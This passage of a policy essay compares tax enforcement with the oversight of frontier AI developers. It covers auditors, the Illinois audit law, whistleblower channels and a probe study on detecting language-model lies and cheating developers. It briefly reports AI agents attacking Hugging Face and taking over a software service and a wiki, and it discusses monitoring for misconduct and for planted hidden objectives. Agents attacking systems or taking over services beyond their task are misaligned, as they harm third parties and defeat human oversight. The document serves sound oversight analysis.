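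Neither Britain's AISI nor the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a regulator. The American centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does measurement and evaluation science rather than regulation, as its former adviser Lee Tiedrich says in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). The EU therefore has stronger legal powers than Britain, but it probably has fewer people able to use such powers well.

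### Can AI tools make up for missing staff?

AI could save a small regulator a lot of reading. Suppose a developer hands over 10,000 short transcripts of agents at work, 20 of which show serious misconduct. An AI tool catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Officials then have 515 transcripts to read, including 16 of the 20 that show misconduct. Two people who each read 50 a day would finish in about a week, while reading all 10,000 would take them 20 working weeks.

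The officials would still miss four bad transcripts, and checking the tool would be difficult. If they also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the four. They would also need enough skill to recognise misconduct in the transcripts the tool flagged. METR found that AI readers also make more mistakes than human ones.

The cost of computing power is another obstacle. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, warns in Broadband Breakfast of a "tokenocracy", in which only people who can afford enough AI use can hold developers to account. The $400,000 worth of AI use in METR and Redwood's investigation would be less than 1% of the budget Transformer reported for the AI Office, so the Office could pay for such an investigation itself, though a small country might not be able to.

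A regulator should also avoid checking a developer's work with that developer's own model. It could use a competitor's model, or it could keep confidential files in-house by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. According to The Next Web, programmers in a blind coding comparison ranked Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, some governments may distrust a Chinese model, and one this large needs expensive hardware.

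AI tools may not narrow the gap between regulators and developers, because developers can use them too and get their own newest models first. Still, a regulator only needs to read enough to ask good questions, not to match a developer's staff, and AI can probably help with that reading.

### Inspectors without borders for AI

A similar scheme for AI would lend evaluators from the stronger institutes to governments that have few or none, but it would first need spare experts. TIWB's 2020 review described its supply of experts as "highly constrained", even though tax authorities have existed for generations and have plenty of retired auditors. AI institutes are only a few years old, and an evaluator who retired two years ago may never have tested an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

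But the scheme would not need many people. A programme with seven week-long visits and another seven weeks of preparation and remote help would use 14 weeks of an expert's time. Three full-time experts, equal to 3% of the technical staff AISI had in 2025, could support about 19 programmes over two years. The harder problem is that the best evaluators are most needed at home whenever a developer has a new model to test.

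Sharing access would be harder than finding experts. A tax authority can legally demand a local subsidiary's records and show them to a visiting auditor, but a country with no frontier developer may have nothing comparable to show. Even the AI Office struggled to get access before its powers took effect. The European Parliament's lead on AI complained that Brussels learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog.

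TIWB can sometimes remove the company's name from a file, though some hosts found anonymous discussions less useful. Anonymity would hardly work for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that an expert could often guess the company. The expert would therefore need a binding duty of secrecy. A leak could do more harm than in tax if it showed attackers how to get past a model's safeguards.

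Smaller countries could start with work that needs no special access. An evaluator could teach local officials to read developers' published safety frameworks, test released models in the local language, and investigate incidents at hospitals and banks that use the models. When institutes test a model together, as the American and British institutes did in 2024, they could invite an official from a third country if the developer agreed.

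An exchange between AISI and the AI Office might be even more useful. British evaluators could advise on a case where the EU had used its legal powers to get access. The Commission's citizenship rule stops most of them from joining its staff, but TIWB's hosts avoid a similar problem by treating foreign auditors as advisers. Conflicts of interest would need attention, particularly if an evaluator had worked for the developer or hoped to.

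Keeping the skills may be the hardest part. AI developers pay far more than governments, so a small agency that trained two good evaluators could easily lose both. Written tests and checklists would remain after the evaluators left, but would go out of date faster than a manual on royalties. By January 2020, 12 of TIWB's former host countries were at some stage of requesting another programme, which could mean that the first had been useful or that it had not built enough lasting skill. The organisers of an AI scheme should expect repeat requests too, and plan regular visits over many years instead of a single programme.

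## Outside experts and independent auditors

A regulator that can't recruit or keep enough specialists can hire them from outside for a single case. The IRS did this when it audited Microsoft. The agency's lawyers on the case believed it was by far the largest tax audit in American history. Tax audits are normally secret, but this one ended up in court. Kiel (2020), in *When the IRS got tough on Microsoft, the tech giant got tougher*, reconstructed the audit from thousands of pages of court documents, public records and accounts from IRS employees.

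### How Microsoft moved profits to Puerto Rico

Since 1989 Microsoft had run a factory in Humacao, Puerto Rico, where about 85 people copied Windows and Office onto CDs. Puerto Rico is a US territory with its own tax system, and the tax break that made the factory worthwhile was due to expire after 2005. The accounting firm KPMG proposed a much bigger use for the factory. A new Puerto Rican subsidiary would make the CDs for North and South America and buy the rights to Microsoft's technology, which would entitle it to a share of the profits. Puerto Rico agreed to tax the subsidiary at 0% to 2% for 15 years in return for 46 more jobs.

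The IRS calculated that the subsidiary would pay its parent about $31 billion over ten years and receive almost $70 billion. The tax on the $39 billion difference would have been about $13.7 billion at the American rate of 35%, but it was close to nothing in Puerto Rico.

The affiliate in the royalty example owned a patent and charged too much for it. Microsoft's affiliate was the buyer, so the group gained if the price was too low. A low sales forecast helps to justify a low price. Eli Hoory, the IRS attorney who led the audit, testified that Microsoft had assumed 4% growth for tax purposes while telling investors to expect 10% to 12%. Over ten years, revenue growing 4% a year rises by about half, while revenue growing 11% a year almost triples. Hoory also said that a calculation error had understated revenues by about $15 billion.

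This is one side's account of a dispute. But the forecast for investors was public, so an auditor who thought to look for it could compare the two figures without Microsoft's help. Other evidence existed only in the company's files. One executive had called the deal a "pure tax play" in a written self-evaluation. Another had scheduled a meeting with KPMG as "a verbal briefing with no handouts and no e-mail". The IRS obtained the e-mail that said so, but there were no handouts to obtain.

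### The IRS hires a law firm

The IRS nearly settled for much less. By May 2011 it had audited the deal for four years and sent Microsoft its findings. It had used only one outside expert, an economist. That month Samuel Maruca, a tax lawyer from private practice, took charge of a new transfer pricing unit, which grew to about 60 people, half of them from outside the agency. Maruca and Hoory thought the earlier auditors had accepted too many of Microsoft's numbers, so the IRS withdrew its findings in early 2012 and began collecting more evidence.

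In May 2014 the IRS hired Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that specialises in big lawsuits, for $2,185,500. Fuller and Forst's *US Inbound* quotes the contract, under which the firm would review the key documents and "work collaboratively with the Service to support the examination". Its top partners charged more than $1,000 an hour, so the fee would have covered at most about 2,200 hours of their time, or roughly one partner's working year.

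Microsoft learned of the contract from a letter about scheduling interviews. It objected that Quinn Emanuel also represented competitors such as Google. When a Quinn Emanuel partner pressed Microsoft employees for answers, the company's lawyers cut off the questioning.

Meanwhile, the legal deadline for finishing the audit was approaching. Microsoft had handed over more than a million pages, but not everything the IRS had asked for, and many of the pages were irrelevant, according to Hoory. In October 2014 the IRS issued a designated summons, a rarely used order that suspends the deadline while a court decides whether the company must comply.

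Microsoft asked the court to quash the summons, arguing that only IRS employees may question witnesses and that the agency had in effect put private lawyers in charge of the audit. One of Microsoft's attorneys said that litigators "know how to win", whereas the IRS was supposed to find the right number. Fuller and Forst, both tax advisers, also complained that a private firm was doing work that only the government had done before. Judge Ricardo Martinez was "troubled" by the hiring because it was unprecedented, but ruled that it was legal. The firm's role was limited, and the IRS supervised it.

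Microsoft and its allies had more success in Congress. In 2015 they formed a coalition to lobby against the IRS's tactics, which they said could spread to audits of small businesses. The IRS had used an outside attorney in one audit, while completing about 18,000 audits of corporations with more than $1 billion in assets between 2010 and 2018. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 nevertheless barred the agency from having an outside attorney question a witness under oath. It also added steps the IRS must follow before issuing a designated summons or denying a company an internal appeal. The agency can still hire outsiders to analyse evidence.

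### A $28.9 billion claim, still unresolved

In January 2020, more than five years after the summons, Martinez ordered the release of almost all the remaining documents. He concluded that "a significant purpose, if not the sole purpose" of the transactions was to avoid or evade tax. In September 2023 the IRS told Microsoft it owed another $28.9 billion for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. The $28.9 billion is more than double the tax on $39 billion, so the claim presumably covers other profits too.

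Microsoft's *An update on our IRS tax audit* rejects the claim. The company says its subsidiaries shared the cost of developing the technology, under an arrangement the IRS's rules allow, so they were entitled to the profits. It also says it has paid more than $67 billion in US taxes since 2004, has changed its structure since the years in question, and could have the bill reduced by up to $10 billion because of taxes it paid under a 2017 law. In its accounts for the quarter to 31 March 2026, Microsoft was still contesting the claim through the IRS's appeals office and was prepared to go to court afterwards. The IRS was still auditing 2014 to 2017.

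Microsoft has good reason to appeal. The IRS's inspector general found in 2016 that appeals reduced the tax owed in transfer pricing audits by 81% on average. A reduction of that size would leave Microsoft owing about $5.5 billion. Appeals officers often settle for much less because they fear the agency would lose in court, according to *How a slick accounting maneuver led to a $29 billion tax bill* (Kiel, 2023).

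The outside lawyers' contribution is hard to judge. Hoory presented the team's findings to Microsoft in January 2014, four months before the contract, so they weren't Quinn Emanuel's work. The specialists who joined the IRS as employees probably mattered more. The contract cost less than a hundredth of one percent of the eventual claim, but it gave Microsoft an argument that helped prolong the court fight and change the law.

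An AI regulator can reduce this risk by getting clear legal authority before it hires anyone. The EU AI Act already lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, so a developer would struggle to make Microsoft's argument there. The Office should still keep its own officials in charge of interviews. It should also avoid experts who also work for the developer's competitors, a concern Microsoft reasonably raised.

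### Who pays the outsider, and who gets the findings

A company can also pay or invite outsiders to examine it. This changes the incentives, even if the same person does the same work.

| Outsider | Who chooses and pays | Who gets the full findings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert for the regulator | The regulator | The regulator | Quinn Emanuel and the IRS |
| Auditor under a legal duty | The developer | The developer, and others only if the law says so | Illinois from 2028 |
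| Invited evaluator | The developer chooses, and may or may not pay | The developer, and others if it agrees | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |

An expert working for the regulator loses nothing by displeasing the company, but may see only what the regulator obtains. An auditor under a legal duty can have a right to see the records, but depends on the company for its fees. An invited evaluator may see a lot, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face, but only while the company agrees. All three are supposed to tell the truth about the company to someone outside it, unlike the advisers who helped Chilean multinationals pay less tax.

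### The case for third-party audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for auditing AI developers. Under it, private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. Audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

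Brundage and colleagues argue that publication can't replace independent audits, because developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. Developers can't simply check themselves either. A safety team may face pressure to narrow its tests or approve a model early to meet a release date, and people who work closely together can stop noticing their shared assumptions. Some evidence suggests that outsiders help. Before release, British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed.

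Their other main argument is that audits would help careful developers compete. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety work, and customers can't tell the two apart. A credible audit would let the careful developer prove the difference. It would also give insurers and business customers a shared assessment, so they would not each have to investigate the model.

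Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from a market in audits. But the paper is candid about how little an audit can currently prove. It defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess particular systems. The paper recommends this as a baseline for frontier AI.
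- At level 2 they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company more broadly. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At level 3 they take still fewer of the company's claims on trust.
- At level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even an audit that met the near-term goal could miss deception by a determined liar. It could still catch honest mistakes and sloppy work, which are probably more common, and would make lying harder.

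An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails, much as a pricing agreement lapses when a critical assumption fails.

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use third parties. Illinois will require a developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, which can't depend on the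 result.

Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor needs technical expertise in AI safety and checks both the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may impose security and confidentiality rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

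DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision in the law that explicitly entitles any state body to the unredacted audit report. The officials who receive the yearly report may therefore see no more than the public does. Investigators might obtain the unredacted report later by other legal means, since the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

Auditing only for compliance is also narrow, because a developer largely decides what its safety framework promises. If the framework promises one hacking test before release, and the developer runs one weak test, an auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by having auditors apply industry best practice as well as the company's own policies, and choose their own measures instead of validating the company's.

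The Illinois audit is still worth having. It would check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, which outsiders currently have no reliable way to learn. Expecting an audit also gives developers a reason to keep proper records.

### The dispute over publication

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential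 information.

A recent case involving METR and Anthropic shows why small differences in wording can matter. Anthropic announced in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed from the announcement. Anthropic's central private estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

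The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. An outside reader noticed the omissions and was able to say so, which is a point in favour of such reviews. But the public still couldn't see most of the evidence behind either version.

Developers need a way to remove secrets from an evaluation report, because evaluators may not recognise what a competitor could learn from a detail. But a right to approve the whole report would also let the company soften the conclusions. A better contract would let the company ask for specific facts to be removed, while the evaluator kept control of the conclusions and stated what kind of evidence was missing. The regulator should get the unredacted report.

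### How much access does an auditor need?

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data and computing power could make up for an auditor's lack of access to a model, which arguments about audits often treat as the only thing that matters. The researchers simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the model a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power.

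With the least access, a probe received only the model's answers. With more access, it also received the model's confidence in each answer, and then data from the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer.

In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 0.10. In the second, it had to detect a developer that cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The first two tasks each used more than a thousand small models, and the third used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

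For detecting cheating and lies, the study used a score that is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

| Task | More model access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is fairly large | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting a cheating developer | Raises the score by about 0.19 in total | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but only with access | Rarely helps |
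| Detecting a language model's lies | Adds 0.13 for the first hidden layer, and 0.01 or less for each further one | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

A fairness gap shows up in the model's answers, so an auditor who can ask enough questions hardly needs to look inside the model. But a probe for cheating that used only the answers scored 0.50, no better than chance, however much data or computing power it had. A developer could cheat a real auditor in a similar way, by answering the auditor's questions with a safer model than the one it sells.

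More data could make up for only part of the missing access when probes were used to detect lies. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The developer would not need to reveal much, because the layer closest to the answer provided almost all of the benefit. But results differed across the four models. For Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

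The most worrying result is that the probes learned to recognise particular kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on average on new kinds. For one new kind, two of the models were no better than guessing. More data often made the probes worse at recognising new kinds, probably because they became too specialised.

The study's exact numbers won't carry over to a frontier model, because real auditors don't have thousands of labelled examples of a developer's deceptions to learn from and can use methods other than probes. But the study can help regulators negotiate when a developer refuses to reveal a model's hidden layers. More queries might make up for the missing access in a fairness audit, but they wouldn't be enough to detect a cheating developer.

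### Independence when there are only a few clients

An auditor with 200 equal clients loses 0.5% of its income if one leaves, while an auditor of frontier AI might have only five equal clients and would lose 20%. Illinois forbids developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them or buy other services from them. Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions covering model access, result-dependent pay and when to withdraw from a case.

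Under the earlier deterrence formula, fines must be larger if auditors lose their independence. Suppose hiding a problem is worth 100 to a developer, and an auditor who examines every developer recognises 80% of hidden problems. If the auditor reports all of these, a fine of 25 is enough to deter developers from hiding problems. If the auditor keeps quiet about half of them to keep the client, the chance of discovery falls to 40%, and the fine has to be 150.

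Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. All developers could pay into a fund that the regulator uses to hire auditors and assign them. Developers could reasonably object to an auditor who works for a competitor, as Microsoft did, so they might have the right to reject one or two proposed auditors.

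A stricter rule on conflicts of interest would leave fewer people to choose from. Even the IRS, which could choose from all of America's lawyers, couldn't get its first choice for the Microsoft case because of a conflict. Qualified AI evaluators are much scarcer than lawyers, so a regulator might have to let some former employees of one developer audit another, and manage the remaining risk by putting people with different backgrounds on the same team.

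### Getting access in time

Companies can withdraw access from invited evaluators at any time. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company may have legitimate reasons to refuse, but oversight is unreliable if it requires the company's consent.

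A legal right to access solves only part of the problem. The IRS had that right but still needed more than five years to get the last of Microsoft's documents. After a similar delay, an AI auditor would receive the records of a model the developer had long since replaced. The Illinois law entitles auditors to what is "reasonably necessary", a phrase that could lead to long legal disputes.

A deadline with an automatic consequence would give the developer a reason to provide material quickly. If the material didn't arrive within, say, 30 days, the auditor would have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, and the regulator would treat the audit as failed. An auditor might demand too much, so the developer should be able to get a quick ruling from the regulator on disputed requests.

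### Can a weak regulator judge the auditor?

A regulator that can't assess a model may not be able to assess an audit of it either. If it accepts every report from a qualified auditor, developers can choose the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. It would also need expert staff, but a single body could serve many regulators.

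Even a small agency could test auditors by giving them models with known flaws. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. A government institute with more expertise could prepare such models, so the agency would only have to count the flaws each auditor found, without being able to find them itself.

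Auditors might learn to find planted flaws and still miss real ones, just as the probes missed new kinds of lie. The institute would therefore have to keep inventing new flaws, and a pass should count only as a minimum qualification. But an auditor that kept missing even the planted flaws would be easy to identify, and the regulator could stop accepting its reports.

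## Information from third parties and insiders

Even a good, independent auditor works mostly from what the company hands over. For ordinary taxpayers, tax authorities often have a better source, called third-party reporting. Employers report what they paid each worker, and banks report how much interest they paid each customer. Officials can then compare a tax return with figures the taxpayer didn't supply.

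Third-party reporting works because the third party has no reason to help the taxpayer lie. An employer deducts wages from its own profit, so if it paid a worker 50 and reported 40, it would pay tax on the other 10 itself. A bank gains nothing by hiding a customer's interest income. Comparing the third party's figure with the taxpayer's also takes little skill, and a computer can do it for every return. In the earlier formula, the chances of examination and recognition are therefore both close to 1.

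### The Danish audit experiment

In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half. The next year, randomly chosen people in both halves received letters threatening an audit.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Danes seem to have reported their wages honestly largely because they had no chance to hide them. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. The earlier audits and the letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, which needed almost no correction. Higher tax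 rates led people to hide more self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance.

The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not which income third parties reported. People who want to cheat may choose work that nobody reports, which would make third-party reporting look more effective than it is. The letter results don't have this weakness, and they also support the view that third-party reporting reduces cheating.

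American figures show a similar gap. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the misreporting rate is 1% for wages but about 55% for income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some farm and rental income. Reporting doesn't explain the whole difference, because employers also withhold tax from wages. The IRS finds that compliance is higher with third-party reporting, and higher still with withholding.

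### Why nobody can report the right transfer price

In the royalty example, the affiliate in country B could accurately report that it received 80. That wouldn't help country A's auditors, who already know that the company paid 80 and want to know whether unrelated companies would have agreed on 30. Both parties to the deal belong to the same group and gain from the same answer. Even an honest bank that handled the payment could report only its size.

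Some outside data still helps, especially where the company has a reason to tell someone else a different story. Suppose the group sold parts to country A instead of licensing a patent, and A charged a 10% customs duty. Raising the price by 10 would save the group 2 in income tax but cost it 1 in duty. The group might declare a low price to customs and a high one to the tax authority, and an official with both records could catch it. But customs duties generally apply to goods, so customs records help much less with royalties.

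Filings abroad can show whether the affiliate in B described its staff and their work differently to its own government, and the country-by-country reports that tax authorities exchange help auditors decide where to look. Auditors can also compare the forecasts a company uses for tax with those it gives investors, which it wants to sound promising. The IRS found Microsoft's two growth rates this way.

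### Data that nobody used

Good data doesn't help a tax authority that can't use it. In 2010 the United States passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which pushes foreign banks to report accounts held by American taxpayers. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of the payments it receives from the United States. Taxpayers must also report their large foreign assets, so the IRS should be able to match the two reports, as it does for wages. Congress's tax staff expected the law to raise $8.7 billion by 2020.

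The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the agency had spent about $574 million on the law by then. TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022) reports that the two campaigns created to follow up on the data had sent 847 letters and assessed no tax. Other audits had led to assessments of $14 million, or about 2 cents for each dollar spent.

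Many of the banks' records had missing or invalid taxpayer numbers, so the IRS couldn't match them to taxpayers. The campaign on individuals began with people who had filed the form but understated their assets, and left out those who hadn't filed at all. TIGTA counted more than 330,000 apparent non-filers with foreign accounts over $50,000, though some probably appeared because of errors in the data. Congress had given the IRS no money to carry out the law.

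These figures may understate the law's effect. Some people probably declared their accounts because they expected their bank to report them, and nobody knows how much tax that brought in. In Denmark, too, the main benefit of third-party reports was that people didn't try to cheat. But this benefit may fade if taxpayers learn that nobody is matching the records.

An earlier audit, TIGTA's *Exchange of Information Capabilities Are Underutilized by the Internal Revenue Service* (2017), reported that 28 countries sent the IRS about 10.5 million records of Americans' foreign income from 2011 to 2015. The agency loaded nearly all of them into a searchable database, but only 61 of the 11,358 front-line staff who audit taxpayers and collect debts had permission to search it.

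TIGTA searched for 109 people who each owed more than $50,000 and had links to certain foreign countries, and found records on 22 of them. The IRS had stopped pursuing five of the 22 because they seemed too poor to pay. The database also held 308,000 records from two countries that were hidden from searches. The managers didn't know this until TIGTA told them, and after staff turnover nobody could clearly explain why the records were hidden.

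### Who outside an AI developer knows something

AI regulators can't yet check a developer's statements against routine outside reports, but several groups know things that a developer might leave out.

| Source | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Reason to stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | How much computing power a developer buys | What the models can do | The developer is a big customer, and some suppliers own part of it |
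| Customers and firms that build on a model | Failures of released models | Internal models | They depend on the developer |
| Victims and outside researchers | Attacks and odd behaviour online | Which developer is responsible | Embarrassment, or a wish to keep a weakness secret |
| Staff | Skipped tests, ignored alerts and internal use | Work outside their own team | Pay, shares and careers |

Outsiders made the first public reports of both the Hugging Face break-in and the takeover of the German wiki. But Hugging Face didn't know on 16 July who had attacked it, while OpenAI had known since 5 July that its agents had taken over a software service. An agency that received reports from both companies might have connected them a few days before OpenAI did. That would have been too late to prevent the attack, but early enough to question OpenAI soon after the events.

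### Reports from cloud and chip suppliers

Computing power is the closest thing in AI to wages, because a supplier measures it to bill for it. Suppose a cloud provider reports that a developer rented 50,000 chips for 100 days, and that each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips could have done at most about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.7 × 10²⁶ at 40% of full speed. If the developer says it has trained no model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the regulator has good reason to ask how the chips were used. The developer may have used them legitimately to train several smaller models or serve customers.

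Such reports would help with the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs to know that an internal model exists before it can demand information about it. But the reports would reveal little about danger. For example, the bill for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack probably looked like the bill for any other test.

American policy on these reports is unsettled. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* ("know your customer") would require cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the government could also restrict access for foreign users it considers dangerous. The department doesn't appear to have made the rule final. Even if it did, checks on foreign customers would reveal little about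 American developers.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports to most countries. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, those limits could rise for providers that met strict security standards and agreed to stringent reporting. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that this announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, so its reporting duties still legally apply, though the department has said it will not enforce them.

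Other measures are narrower. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes official advice on spotting customers who may be diverting chips. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 makes rigorous customer checks a condition of some chip exports to China. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March the US withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. All these measures are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power away from hostile users. An AI regulator that wanted to know how much computing power went into a particular developer's models would need a new rule.

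Cloud providers that report on AI developers may not be independent of them. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A report that triggered an investigation could lower the value of the provider's own stake in the developer. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the cloud provider and the developer are the same company, much as the buyer and seller in transfer pricing belong to the same group.

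I still expect suppliers' figures to be more reliable than a developer's own, because a cloud provider uses the same records to bill customers and calculate its revenue. Falsifying them would mean falsifying its accounts too. For companies that own their data centres, a regulator could ask the electricity supplier how much power each site used, which gives a cruder upper limit on the computing done there.

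To guard against the kind of trouble the IRS has had with missing taxpayer numbers, a regulator could issue a number for each large training run and require the developer and its suppliers to use it in their reports. This would cost little, and without it the regulator might receive a bill in the name of a subsidiary and a safety report under the name of a model, with no way to connect them.

### Three European channels

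The AI Office has separate channels for different kinds of informant. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for people with a professional connection to a developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists these as employees, contractors, shareholders and managers. They can anonymously submit reports, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The follow-up questions matter because an insider's first report will often leave out something the regulator needs.

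The EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened in November 2025, but the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) notes that EU protection against retaliation would cover reports under the Act only from 2 August 2026. Until then, informants therefore had to rely mainly on staying anonymous. The Commission doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool.

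Companies that build products on another developer's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July. They can complain about missing documentation, poor risk assessment or unreported incidents, but must identify themselves and give reasons. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small company might still hesitate because the developer could guess who had complained and the company may have no good replacement for the model.

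People who don't build products on a general-purpose model can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, but it doesn't cover breaches of the rules on those models. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki would therefore have had no dedicated form for complaining about OpenAI, unless they also built products on its models. They could still have written to the AI Office, but a form open to outside researchers would cost little and might bring in some of the best reports.

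### What California's law does for staff

Staff are the only people on the list who routinely see internal models, but they have interests of their own. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but an employee with a mortgage and less in savings might well have signed.

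The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans contracts that stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It also bans retaliation against employees who make these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell their directors about reports each quarter.

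LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the protection has large gaps. Any employee may report a breach of the law, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. But if a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it. These are employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear who qualifies. Contractors don't, even though developers often hire them to test models. An earlier draft of the bill included them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

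The danger must also involve a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose an OpenAI employee had learned on 5 July that agents had taken over the software service, and the employee wanted to warn the attorney general. Unless the company had broken a law or its own framework, the employee would have had to judge whether the takeover could lead to a disaster on that scale. Most people would find that very hard to judge, and might reasonably decide to say nothing.

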